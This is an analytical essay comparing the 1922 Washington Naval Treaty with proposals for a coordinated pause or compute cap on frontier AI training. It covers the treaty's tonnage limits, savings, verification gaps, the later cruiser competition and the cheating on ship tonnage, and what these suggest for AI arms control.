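# The Washington Naval Treaty as a Model for a Coordinated Pause in AI Development

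## The analogy and what it compares

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, during a naval building race that none of them could comfortably afford. The treaty limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships of the day), mainly by displacement tonnage, the weight of water a ship displaces. The largest navies agreed to scrap existing ships, and all five agreed, with listed exceptions, to lay down no new capital ships for ten years. A century later, a few writers on artificial intelligence have looked to the treaty when asking whether the companies and countries competing to build more capable AI could slow down or stop together.

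A navy needs battleships chiefly because other navies have them. If one power builds four and its rival builds four in response, both have spent money and neither fleet has gained on the other. A limit on both keeps the balance about the same for less money, and perhaps with less risk of war. Leaders at the time understood the savings. Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament that the Washington conference would let the country cut military spending, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy.

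Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also spend heavily to keep up with one another. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of US GDP. If much of that money only keeps each firm level with the others, and if more capable models are also more dangerous, then a shared limit could both save money and reduce danger.

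Battleships earned no revenue, whereas data centres have paying customers, so firms would invest some of the $670 billion even without rivals. The competitors also differ. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a historian's case for AI arms control, identifies two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. The governments that signed the 1922 treaty owned the ships it limited. An AI agreement would have to reach private companies through their governments, or the companies would have to make their own agreement.

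### Training runs and compute

A current AI model consists of a set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. In training, software feeds the model an example, measures the error in its output, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, then moves to the next example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes both the long first round of training and later rounds that refine a finished model. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time.

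Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run their models. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A run on this scale needs a large building because finishing it within months takes thousands of chips. By the same paper's estimate, sixteen H100s, a type of AI chip from the American company Nvidia, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming they work efficiently. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips about 200 years. To finish it in three months, a developer would need about 13,000 chips, which would cost some $400 million at that price, not including the building, cooling or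 electricity.

Models improve through better algorithms as well as more compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a training run could reach the same capability with about one-eightieth of the operations. Warship design also improved between the wars, but not enough to fit a battleship's power into a hull one-eightieth the weight.

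### Pause, pacing and compute cap

Writers on AI policy often use "pause" to mean several different things. In the strict sense, a pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for an open-ended pause that would last, possibly for decades, until the parties judged that development could continue safely.

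Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is an early worked example. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The post caps runs at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and raises the exponent by 0.2 each year, so the cap grows by about 58 per cent a year and reaches 10²⁵ in 2027. The starting year is deliberately set at 2022, because if the cap started from whatever level developers had reached on the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to stall the talks.

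A compute cap, an agreed upper limit on compute, can serve either purpose. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed an early version, a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a set threshold. A cap need not amount to a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving even under a cap below the level developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

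The effect on spending also depends heavily on what the cap applies to. If it limits only the size of a single training run, a developer can still build as many data centres as it likes and fill them with customers' work. A limit on the total capacity that anyone may build directly restricts capital expenditure, the spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The naval treaty limited both the tonnage of any one capital ship and the total tonnage of each power's capital ships. The limit on total tonnage, together with the halt to new building, did most to relieve the powers' budgets.

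### Why nobody stops first

Suppose two developers both think that the next generation of models is too dangerous, or too expensive, to rush. Pressing on still looks better to each of them, because it wins customers and a lead if the rival holds back and avoids losing them if the rival presses on. So both press on, and both like the result less than if they had held back together. This is a coordination problem, and it can arise even among sensible people.

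Finke describes the present competition as a race among actors who "individually wish, or claim to wish" to slow down but cannot, since the others would overtake them. The qualification "or claim to wish" is sensible, because a company that calls for everyone to stop may be sincere, or may have noticed that the call commits it to nothing while no one else agrees. PauseAI, which lobbies for a halt, asks for a global pause because, it says, no country or company can be expected to give up its competitive advantage alone.

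After signing an agreement, each party would still do best by secretly breaking it while the other complies, and each knows that the other can work this out. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes the difficulty as one of timing, because a party has to slow down now even though its rival may already have decided not to. Such agreements therefore rely on verification, the means by which parties check on one another.

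All of this assumes that both sides would rather stop together than race, which may not be true. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, a study of what arms control can teach AI policy, that if a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive, the country in front has little reason to accept even monitoring, let alone a limit. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take roughly that position in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that China favours limits because it is behind and intends to cheat, and that the United States should move as fast as it can while denying its rivals chips. If they are right, a treaty could not benefit both sides, so the naval comparison fails.

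### Who has used the naval comparison

Few people have compared the Washington Naval Treaty to a pause in AI development, and they have done so for different purposes. One comparison appears in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. Overhang is capability that builds up unused during a limit and can be released quickly when the limit ends. The post describes how a technology may stop progressing while its inputs keep improving, as chips might during a halt to AI training. A reader suggested the Washington treaty as an example, citing the burst of warship building that followed it. The post's author checked the figures and found the tonnage records too unreliable to show much. That conclusion seems right, since a world war also followed the treaty and would have increased warship building anyway.

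The fullest use of the analogy is in the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. They cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what the parties already possess, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and they add in a footnote that it listed those ships by name. They also cite the inventories of ships that the parties gave one another. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version of the draft's rules on training, *Article IV*, which includes the same footnote, so the two documents count as one use of the analogy.

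Finke gives the treaty a short entry in an appendix on how comparable agreements end. It appeals to him because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist. But he calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union perhaps the closest match.

In the remaining case, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses the treaty as a warning against signing anything that limits AI. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, argues that the countries that kept to the treaty spent years shaping their navies around limits that Japan then abandoned. It adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor measure of what the model can do. That is a fair point about parameters, but the proposals for a cap use training compute, which is a more useful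 measure. A stronger objection would be that the number of operations needed for a given capability is falling.

These writers take from the treaty a point of drafting, an exit clause, a possible overhang or a cautionary tale. None of them uses it to argue that a limit on AI would save anyone money. The financial argument for a pause has developed separately and has mostly not yet been connected to the naval case.

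AI is most often compared with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds that this analogy appears to have won out over the dozens of others that analysts have tried, and thinks it is leading policy astray. Daley works from the history of nuclear test bans and Ferguson from the Cold War, and most of the other precedents in Scher and colleagues' draft are nuclear treaties. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers four cases, chosen largely because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Naval limits are not among them, though Vermeer considered only technologies developed since the Second World War. The nuclear cases offer far more evidence about inspection but less about a race that the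 competitors wanted to leave because of the expense, which is the main reason to study the 1922 treaty.

### Four questions for every case

This comparison is loose, so we should ask the same four questions about the treaty, the draft agreements on AI and any promise a company makes: what do the parties measure, who bears the burden, who can check compliance, and what happens when a party wants to leave?

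A useful measure tracks what the parties fear, and they can calculate it in advance. Tonnage met both conditions fairly well. A naval architect could state a battleship's displacement before construction began, and a heavier ship was generally stronger. A developer can also estimate the compute for a training run in advance, but the link between compute and capability is weaker and keeps changing. Daley accepts this and describes a compute threshold as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". He notes that some models also gain new abilities when they use more compute to answer a question, with no new training run to count.

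Different groups bear the costs of a race and the costs of stopping it. Taxpayers paid for the battleships, and shipyards and their workers lost orders when building stopped. Investors and lenders pay for most of the AI race. Ferguson lists few things that could slow it, and one is the capacity of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of capital expenditure over five years. Under a limit, chipmakers and builders would lose sales, and developers would save only the money they had not already spent or committed by contract.

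Compliance seems easier to check for battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. A cluster of thousands of chips is also conspicuous because, as Daley says, it draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But it is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The same cluster may serve customers, permitted research and military work, and an inspector who learns enough to tell these apart may also learn trade or state secrets. Dodge and Hochberg go further and say that effective inspection is impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without changing anything an inspector could count.

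The 1922 treaty let a party leave without giving a reason, after a minimum term and on two years' notice, and Japan did so. A country that leaves a naval treaty still has to build its ships, which gives the others some time to respond, but a developer released from a cap on training may already own all the chips it needs. Scher and colleagues concede that because their own draft allows existing chips to survive, a country that decided to break out might be able to do so quickly, leaving others little time to stop it.

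## The 1922 treaty: what it limited and what it saved

After the armistice of 1918 three of the victorious powers went on building battleships, each largely because the others did. The United States had the oldest programme. In 1916 it had started on 156 warships, including ten battleships and six battlecruisers, but once it entered the war it put destroyers first, because convoys needed protection from submarines. By the autumn of 1921 it had finished only one of the sixteen capital ships. The other fifteen were between 4 and 86 per cent complete, according to Thomas Buckley in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

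Japan's navy expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific in a war, and it wanted eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers to meet it, a plan known as the eight-eight fleet. Britain cancelled three large ships at the end of the First World War, hoping the Americans would cut back in return, but they kept building. By the winter of 1920–21 the British government had reluctantly decided to build again if it could not get an agreement, since otherwise its navy would drop to third place. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, said he "would pawn his shirt rather than allow America to dominate the seas". Winston Churchill wanted to start about four capital ships a year for four or five years.

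Buckley reports that if the United States, Britain and Japan had all completed their programmes, their capital ship tonnage in 1928 would have been in a ratio of roughly 10 to 11 to 9. After seven more years of very heavy spending, no navy would have had a decisive lead.

None of them could easily afford this. In 1921 the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent and the Japanese economy by more than 8 per cent, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Britain also owed the United States a large war debt, and Lloyd George feared that Washington might demand repayment on harsh terms if the two countries became naval rivals. Conservative newspapers that usually supported the navy turned against new ships. One of their owners, Lord Rothermere, attacked "the folly of the big battleship".

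The United States could best afford a naval race, but its taxpayers did not want one. Buckley finds that the public cared more about tax relief than about preventing war. Congress overwhelmingly passed Senator William Borah's resolution calling for talks with Britain and Japan on cutting naval construction. President Warren Harding, who had campaigned for a big navy, sent out the invitations. He told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but that the United States would race in earnest if they refused to agree.

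### The navies' share of the budget

Japan bore by far the heaviest burden. According to The National Interest, its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of national spending. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American article from April of that year, put naval spending at nearly half of Japan's national revenue, but that figure may include the army. The Evening Post's *Japanese Budget* (1921), a cable from Tokyo, gave half as the share for both services together, but it also put the whole budget at 562 million yen, which is far too small to fit a naval budget of 484 million. A third is the safest estimate for the navy alone.

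Japan's eight-eight fleet would have remained expensive after the ships were finished. Friar Musings' *Naval Treaties* (2026), a personal blog, describes a warning from Japan's vice-minister of finance that building the fleet would consume 20 to 30 per cent of the national budget and that running it would take a similar share. The blog is a weak source, but its figures fit the spending of 1921. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the fleet, said "I am at my wit's end" and complained that national wealth had not kept pace with naval expenditure.

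By 1924–25 the Japanese navy's share had dropped to about 15 per cent, according to an answer in Parliament by the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the British navy (Hansard, 1925). This figure excludes a special war fund, so the fall from a third may be somewhat exaggerated. The First Lord put Britain's own share at about 7 per cent. Another member reasonably objected that this made the British navy look cheap, because interest on the war debt swelled the total.

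According to an April 1922 account, the United States spent less than a tenth of federal revenue on its navy. Buckley shows that after the treaty Congress gave the navy around $350 million a year for the rest of the decade, with little change. So the United States, which could easily have afforded a naval race, was bargaining with a power that was already spending three times as large a share of its budget on its navy.

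### Hughes's opening offer

When the conference opened on 12 November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, named the ships he wanted the three largest navies to give up. Most of the delegates had expected speeches of welcome. Hughes and President Harding both dwelt on the cost of competition in their addresses, which the Senate printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). "One program inevitably leads to another," Hughes said, adding that no power could be expected to make the sacrifice alone.

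Hughes offered to scrap fifteen older American battleships and all fifteen unfinished capital ships, on which the government had already spent more than $330 million. Some of the unfinished ships were 60 to 80 per cent built, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. In return, he asked Britain to give up nineteen old ships and four new ones on which it had just begun to spend money. Japan would scrap ten old ships and seven new ones and abandon eight more that it had planned. Without Britain's four new ships and Japan's eight planned ones, the list came to 66, the total that The Spectator (1921) gave a week later. Nobody would then lay down a capital ship for ten years, and the American, British and Japanese fleets would keep to a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6.

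The ratio depended on whether unfinished ships counted. Hughes included the work already done on them, which favoured the United States because it had the most ships under construction. The Japanese delegation at first countered that existing strength was 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan, as the historian Tadashi Nakatani recounts in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Japan's naval staff believed that Japan needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had made much the same calculation, and therefore insisted on limiting Japan to 60 per cent.

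Katō, who led the Japanese delegation, asked Tokyo what to do. The naval authorities answered that they considered 70 per cent essential but could not let the conference fail. "It is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically," they wrote (quoted in Costlow's 2022 article *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*). An American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley helped Hughes guess this by reading telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. In one from late November, which Yardley published in his memoir, *The American Black Chamber* (1931), Tokyo told the delegates to try for 65 per cent and, if they had to, accept 60 in exchange for a freeze on defences in the Pacific. Hughes might have held out for 60 anyway, since his admirals wanted it, but he now knew that Japan was unlikely to walk out.

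### What each side got in return

Katō got the freeze in Article XIX, which barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands and from enlarging the repair facilities they already had there. The rule covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. It exempted Hawaii and, because the British zone began at 110 degrees east, Singapore. A fleet needs a base near where it fights, so Japan's fleet, at 60 per cent of the American tonnage, was considerably stronger in its home waters than the ratio suggests. Hughes could agree to this without giving up much. He believed, correctly according to The National Interest, that Congress would never have paid for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

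Japan also saved one ship, the *Mutsu*, a new battleship with 16-inch guns. Hughes had listed her for scrapping while Japan was hurrying to finish her. The Japanese refused to give her up and offered an older ship, the *Settsu*, instead. To balance the *Mutsu*, the Americans kept two unfinished battleships that they had offered to scrap, and the British won the right to build two new ones.

France was angry to find itself level with Italy and well below Japan. It could not pay for a larger battle fleet while it was still repairing war damage, so it gave way on capital ships, but only after it had blocked any limit on the total tonnage of smaller vessels. Hughes had proposed such limits for the three largest navies, including 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each for the United States and Britain. The British were also pleased to avoid these limits because they wanted more cruisers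 to protect trade across their empire. Buckley thinks they would probably have blocked the proposal themselves if the French had not.

The naval treaty was part of a larger settlement. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and Americans suspected that the alliance protected Japanese expansion in Asia. The Four-Power Treaty, which France also signed, replaced the alliance with a promise to consult in any Pacific dispute. In the Nine-Power Treaty, all the governments at the conference agreed to equal trading rights in China. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who steered the agreements through the Senate, made sure it voted on the Four-Power Treaty before the naval one. Buckley thinks the naval limits depended on this political settlement, and he faults the later conferences for trying to limit ships without one.

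### The terms

Article IV set a ceiling on the total capital ship tonnage that each power could eventually have once it began to replace old ships. The fleets that the powers kept in the meantime were a separate matter, and Chapter II listed them ship by ship. These are the figures from the text in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922):

| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Eventual ceiling | Aircraft carrier ceiling |
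|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty gives the tonnage of some retained fleets in metric tons, which are about 1.6 per cent lighter than the 2,240-pound British tons it uses for the ceilings.

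No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches in calibre. If every replacement were built to the maximum size, the tonnage ceilings would allow fifteen ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The treaty's figures give a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 to 1.67 to 1.67, though many histories give the last two numbers as 1.75.

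The negotiators also agreed to measure ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for sea, with its ammunition, food and fresh water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A navy that needed to cross the Pacific could therefore build large fuel tanks without the oil counting against its allowance. Ships already in service kept the rating their own navy had given them.

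The treaty limited most aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons each. Each power could have two of up to 33,000 tons if it stayed within its total carrier tonnage, and could convert them from hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. Carriers could not mount guns above 8 inches. The same gun limit applied to cruisers and other new warships, which could displace up to 10,000 tons each, but the treaty did not limit their number.

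The treaty set no limit on aircraft. Hughes explained in a note to his original proposal that restricting naval aircraft would not be practicable because navies could easily adapt some types of commercial aircraft. AI chips raise the same difficulty because they also have both civilian and military uses.

The ten-year building holiday ran from 12 November 1921. Britain's two new battleships were an exception, and France and Italy could start new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Otherwise a navy could replace a capital ship only when the ship was twenty years old, though it could start building the replacement three years earlier. A navy could immediately replace a ship that sank in an accident. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each existing ship, but with a few exceptions they could not improve its side armour or main guns.

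Several clauses stopped governments from getting around these limits through other countries' navies. A power could not sell or give a warship to another navy. Its shipyards could not build a larger warship for a foreign customer than the treaty allowed for its own navy. If it went to war, it could not seize for its own use a warship that its yards were building for another country.

Scrapping had to be permanent. A government could sink a ship, break it up or turn it into a target, though it could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, workers had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, range-finders and radio of each condemned ship, along with either its armour or its engines. They then had another year to finish the scrapping.

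### The American fleet, step by step

A reader can trace one fleet from its size in November 1921 to its permitted total using the tonnage in Hughes's proposal and the ship list in the treaty.

| Step | Ships | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capital ships, November 1921 | 33 | 728,390 |
| Add ships under construction | +15 | +618,000 |
| Fleet if the United States finished everything and scrapped nothing | 48 | 1,346,390 |
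| Remove the oldest battleships | −15 | −227,740 |
| Remove all the unfinished ships | −15 | −618,000 |
| Fleet under Hughes's offer | 18 | 500,650 |
| Finish two ships to balance the *Mutsu* | +2 | +65,200 |
| Scrap the *North Dakota* and *Delaware* in exchange | −2 | −40,000 |
| Fleet under the treaty | 18 | 525,850 |

The final figure is 39 per cent of the 1.35 million tons on the third line, but that comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because the navy would soon have retired many of the old ships anyway. The old ships averaged about 15,000 tons each. The United States gave up 28 per cent of the tonnage it already had, mostly the least useful part. Its main concession was the new construction, which averaged more than 41,000 tons a ship.

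### How much the treaty saved

Some historians doubt that the treaty saved much, because governments were already cutting back their navies. Jon Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, points out that Congress had rejected President Wilson's 1919 request to double the 1916 programme, slowed work on the original ships and cut the pay budget too low to crew the existing fleet. In Britain, the cabinet had stopped construction in August 1919. Hoffman concludes that neither navy would have been bigger without the treaties. Costlow also argues that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions governments had already made, and quotes Katō as saying of Japan's programme, "There was no chance of building an eight-eight fleet."

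John Maurer disagrees in the closing chapter of Goldstein and Maurer. Two British attempts to negotiate a naval limit with the Americans had failed in 1919. Before the conference, most informed people, including the head of the British navy, assumed that any agreement would let the United States finish its 1916 ships, and Britain expected to build eight to twelve of its own in reply. If the conference failed, Harding meant to use the failure to win votes in Congress for more building. The Americans might have completed three more battleships within about eighteen months, and governments find it harder to scrap a ship the closer it is to completion.

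The dispute depends on what Congress would have done if the talks had collapsed, which nobody can know. The case for savings looks weakest for the United States. Naval appropriations stayed near $350 million a year, and another historian, William Braisted, suggests that the money not spent on battleships went to two carriers and naval aviation. Hoffman notes that spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level, but 1918 was a war year. Yet if Congress had cut the programme's funding without a treaty, the United States would have received nothing in return, whereas Hughes exchanged ships he might never have been able to finish for limits on two rivals.

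The case that the treaty saved money is strongest for Japan. Katō may have given up hope of building the full eight-eight fleet, but his navy was still taking almost a third of the budget in 1921, and the treaty gave him a reason to cut spending that his officers could not easily overrule. Britain falls somewhere in between, since its spending depended on whether the Americans built. Britain also avoided running costs. Admiral Jellicoe had estimated in 1919 that a Pacific fleet with sixteen capital ships would cost £14 million a year to operate.

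Buckley warns that no historian had yet calculated the treaty's net savings. The powers had to replace their ageing ships in the late 1930s, at slightly higher prices, so the treaty only postponed part of the spending. A proper calculation would also subtract the cost of closing shipyards, losing skilled workers and later training new ones.

### Shipyards, contracts and discharged men

The treaty provided no compensation for builders, workers or sailors, so each government had to settle with its own. Shares in Japanese armament, military supply and shipping companies had fallen heavily within days of Hughes's speech, according to a cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Japan borrowed to pay gratuities to the officers and men it discharged, according to the First Lord's answer in Hansard. Its naval academy admitted fewer than a fifth as many cadets in 1922 as the year before.

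The Americans lost most of the $330 million they had spent on unfinished ships. They recovered some of its value by completing two battleships and converting two battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A private yard in New Jersey had launched the battleship *Washington* in September 1921, but the navy struck the ship from its list two days after the signing and sank it as a target in 1924.

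British admirals worried about the shipyards. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the navy, feared that after ten idle years Britain would no longer be able to build large warships quickly. Lloyd George's government was willing to take that risk. The two new battleships Britain was allowed to build because of the dispute over the *Mutsu* gave its yards some work, but only for part of the ten-year building holiday.

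### Compliance without inspectors

The treaty relied on each power to report its own shipbuilding and gave no one the right to inspect shipyards. Each power had to notify the others of the capital ships and carriers it planned to replace, the dates on which it authorised the replacements and laid their keels, and each new ship's displacement, length, beam and draft. It had to report the measurements again on completion. Hughes originally wanted more, including notice of each scrapping and a list of any parts made in advance, but the final text included neither.

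Governments relied on what they could see for themselves, and a ship without guns or armour was plainly out of service. Naval budgets were public enough for a British minister to quote Japan's in Parliament. A naval architect could also estimate a ship's displacement from its length, beam and draft. But draft lies below the waterline, and an outsider could not easily detect an extra thousand tons or more in a finished hull. Buckley counts the lack of verification among the treaty's weaknesses, although he places most of the serious violations in the 1930s.

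## How navies built around the treaty and how it ended

After 1922 the navies moved much of their effort into cruisers, the largest warships they could still build in any number. Cruisers were faster than battleships and carried less armour. They scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant ships. Most of the newer ones had 6-inch guns, but the treaty allowed 8-inch guns and 10,000 tons. Because any rival might build to that limit, no navy wanted to stay below it.

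In *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931), an American naval writer complained that the negotiators had accidentally created a cruiser "type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although the war had given European navies no reason to want it. He thought the type had raised naval spending "all along the line". The new cruisers could outrun and outgun most aircraft carriers, so future carriers would need heavier guns or stronger escorts. They were also big enough to be worth a torpedo, so destroyers were getting larger and faster. He counted about seventy treaty cruisers and expected navies to want small battlecruisers next to hunt them.

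Later historians agree with much of this. Costlow quotes Stephen Roskill, who judged that the conference made one important class of ship substantially larger and better armed, and Sadao Asada, who found that Japan meant its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. A 1927 article in Papers Past had argued the reverse, since the treaty banned armoured cruisers like those Britain had built before the war, which were as large as 14,600 tons and carried 9.2-inch guns. But navies had already given up on these ships, which were too slow to catch a light cruiser and too weak to fight a battlecruiser, so the ban didn't stop them from building anything they still wanted.

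### How much of the saving went into cruisers

*Naval Treaties* (Krepon, 2012) gives the capital ship tonnage that each of the three largest navies gave up under the Washington treaty. The table roughly compares this tonnage with the number of 8-inch cruisers each navy was allowed under a second treaty, signed in London in 1930.

| Power | Capital ship tons given up | 8-inch cruisers allowed | Cruiser tons, at 10,000 each | Share |
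|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 771,000 | 18 | 180,000 | 23% |
| British Empire | 591,000 | 15 | 150,000 | 25% |
| Japan | 415,000 | 12 | 120,000 | 29% |
| Total | 1,777,000 | 45 | 450,000 | 25% |

A quarter is probably too low, because many of the discarded ships were old and navies would soon have retired them anyway. The United States abandoned about 553,000 tons of unfinished capital ships, excluding the two it completed. Its eighteen cruisers equal a third of that tonnage, or about 45 per cent with two large carriers included. But some of the cruisers were smaller than 10,000 tons, and Britain would have built cruisers to protect its trade under any treaty.

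Krepon calls the building holiday "a fiction" because the competition moved elsewhere, but that goes too far if more than half the tonnage never came back. Legislators also cut naval spending soon after the treaty, according to a 2010 U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval conferences. American spending then levelled off, while Japan's navy took a much smaller share of the national budget than before, even as it built cruisers.

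In the first years, Britain started nearly twice as much tonnage as the other two large navies combined, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history. Congress authorised eight large cruisers but at first paid for only two.

### Carriers from cancelled hulls

The treaty let each power build two carriers from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap, in order "to effect economy", according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States. The United States converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked the *Amagi*, so it converted the battleship *Kaga* instead. The *Akagi* and the *Kaga* were both on the treaty's list of ships for Japan to scrap, which ibiblio reproduces, and both carried aircraft for the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

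Two carriers of the maximum 33,000 tons would take up almost half of the American carrier allowance and four-fifths of the Japanese one. The negotiators classed all existing carriers as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age. They also defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count against the total. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to use this exemption, which the 1930 treaty removed.

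The conversions complied with the treaty and gave naval aviation large, fast ships years before any navy would have paid to build them from scratch. The freeze on Pacific bases had a similar effect. In 1925 the head of the American navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended more carrier aircraft and longer-range submarines to make up for the bases the treaty ruled out.

### Ships heavier than declared

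Thomas Mitchell, in The National Interest's *A New Washington Naval Conference Could Prevent a Deadly South China Sea Showdown*, writes that every party built ships over the limits and understated their displacement, and he blames the lack of verification. Michael Ellis, in the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), retells a milder account from John Jordan's book *Warships After Washington*. In that account, all the powers cheated on the 10,000-ton cruiser limit, but mostly by bending the rules. The Japanese ships exceeded it the most, partly because their designers miscalculated the weight and went further over the limit than they intended.

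Estimates of the Japanese excess vary. *The Treaty Cruisers* (2009), a post on a personal blog, reports that Japan's first class complied at about 8,600 tons, but that the *Nachi* and *Atago* classes exceeded the limit by as much as 4,000 tons. That figure is probably too high for the ships as first built and closer to the excess after later refits.

American designers were so worried about exceeding the limit that they welded joints instead of riveting them and used aluminium where they could. Several of their heavy cruisers ended up lighter than they needed to be, according to a newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers. The navy could not use the leftover tonnage for another 8-inch cruiser, because by then the London treaty had capped the number at eighteen. Mitchell's "all" is therefore too broad for cruisers, but the Americans did interpret a clause loosely for the *Lexington* and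 *Saratoga*, which came to about 36,000 tons each. The navy justified this by claiming the 3,000 tons of extra protection that the treaty allowed for existing ships.

The other powers were slow to learn that some cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge told Congress that the signatories "have fulfilled their obligations faithfully", in a message preserved in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*. He may have been right at the time, since the heaviest Japanese cruisers had not yet entered service. In 1936, when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar, British dockyard staff discovered that it was well over 10,000 tons. The true weights of the Japanese ships seem to have become known only after the Second World War.

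### Geneva, 1927

In his message, Coolidge proposed a conference on the ships that the 1922 treaty had left unlimited in number. He did not think a race in cruisers had begun, but some powers had announced large programmes, and Americans were already calling for more ships because others were building them. Britain and Japan came to Geneva that summer, but France and Italy declined.

The British and the Americans could not agree on how large a cruiser should be or how many each side needed. Britain had fuelling stations along its trade routes and wanted 70 cruisers, many of them small. The United States had few such bases, so its ships had to carry more fuel. The 1931 article estimated that Britain could manage with cruisers of 6,500 tons but America needed at least 9,000. Seventy ships of 6,500 tons total 455,000 tons, enough for 45 of the largest American type. According to the unsigned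 essay *The Naval Arms Race Between the World Wars*, the United States had only 16 cruisers less than twenty years old, against Britain's 48 and Japan's 23. A limit high enough for Britain would therefore have required the United States either to build a huge number of cruisers or to accept permanent inferiority.

The same figures show why the Americans had so little to bargain with in 1927. Hughes had offered to scrap fifteen half-built capital ships in 1921, but Coolidge had almost nothing under construction to give up.

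According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the talks failed because the delegations misjudged one another's priorities and lost their tempers, and because no president or prime minister staked his prestige on success. Before the talks opened, the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth". Winston Churchill, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the quarrel as one over "silly little cruisers" and argued that each country's economy restrained its navy more than any treaty could.

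### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

In the spring of 1927, three American shipbuilding companies, Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, hired William Shearer, a campaigner for a bigger navy, for $25,000 to represent them at the Geneva conference. He spent six weeks there giving people statistics meant to keep the British and Americans from agreeing, according to Time's *Army & Navy*, and claimed credit when the talks failed.

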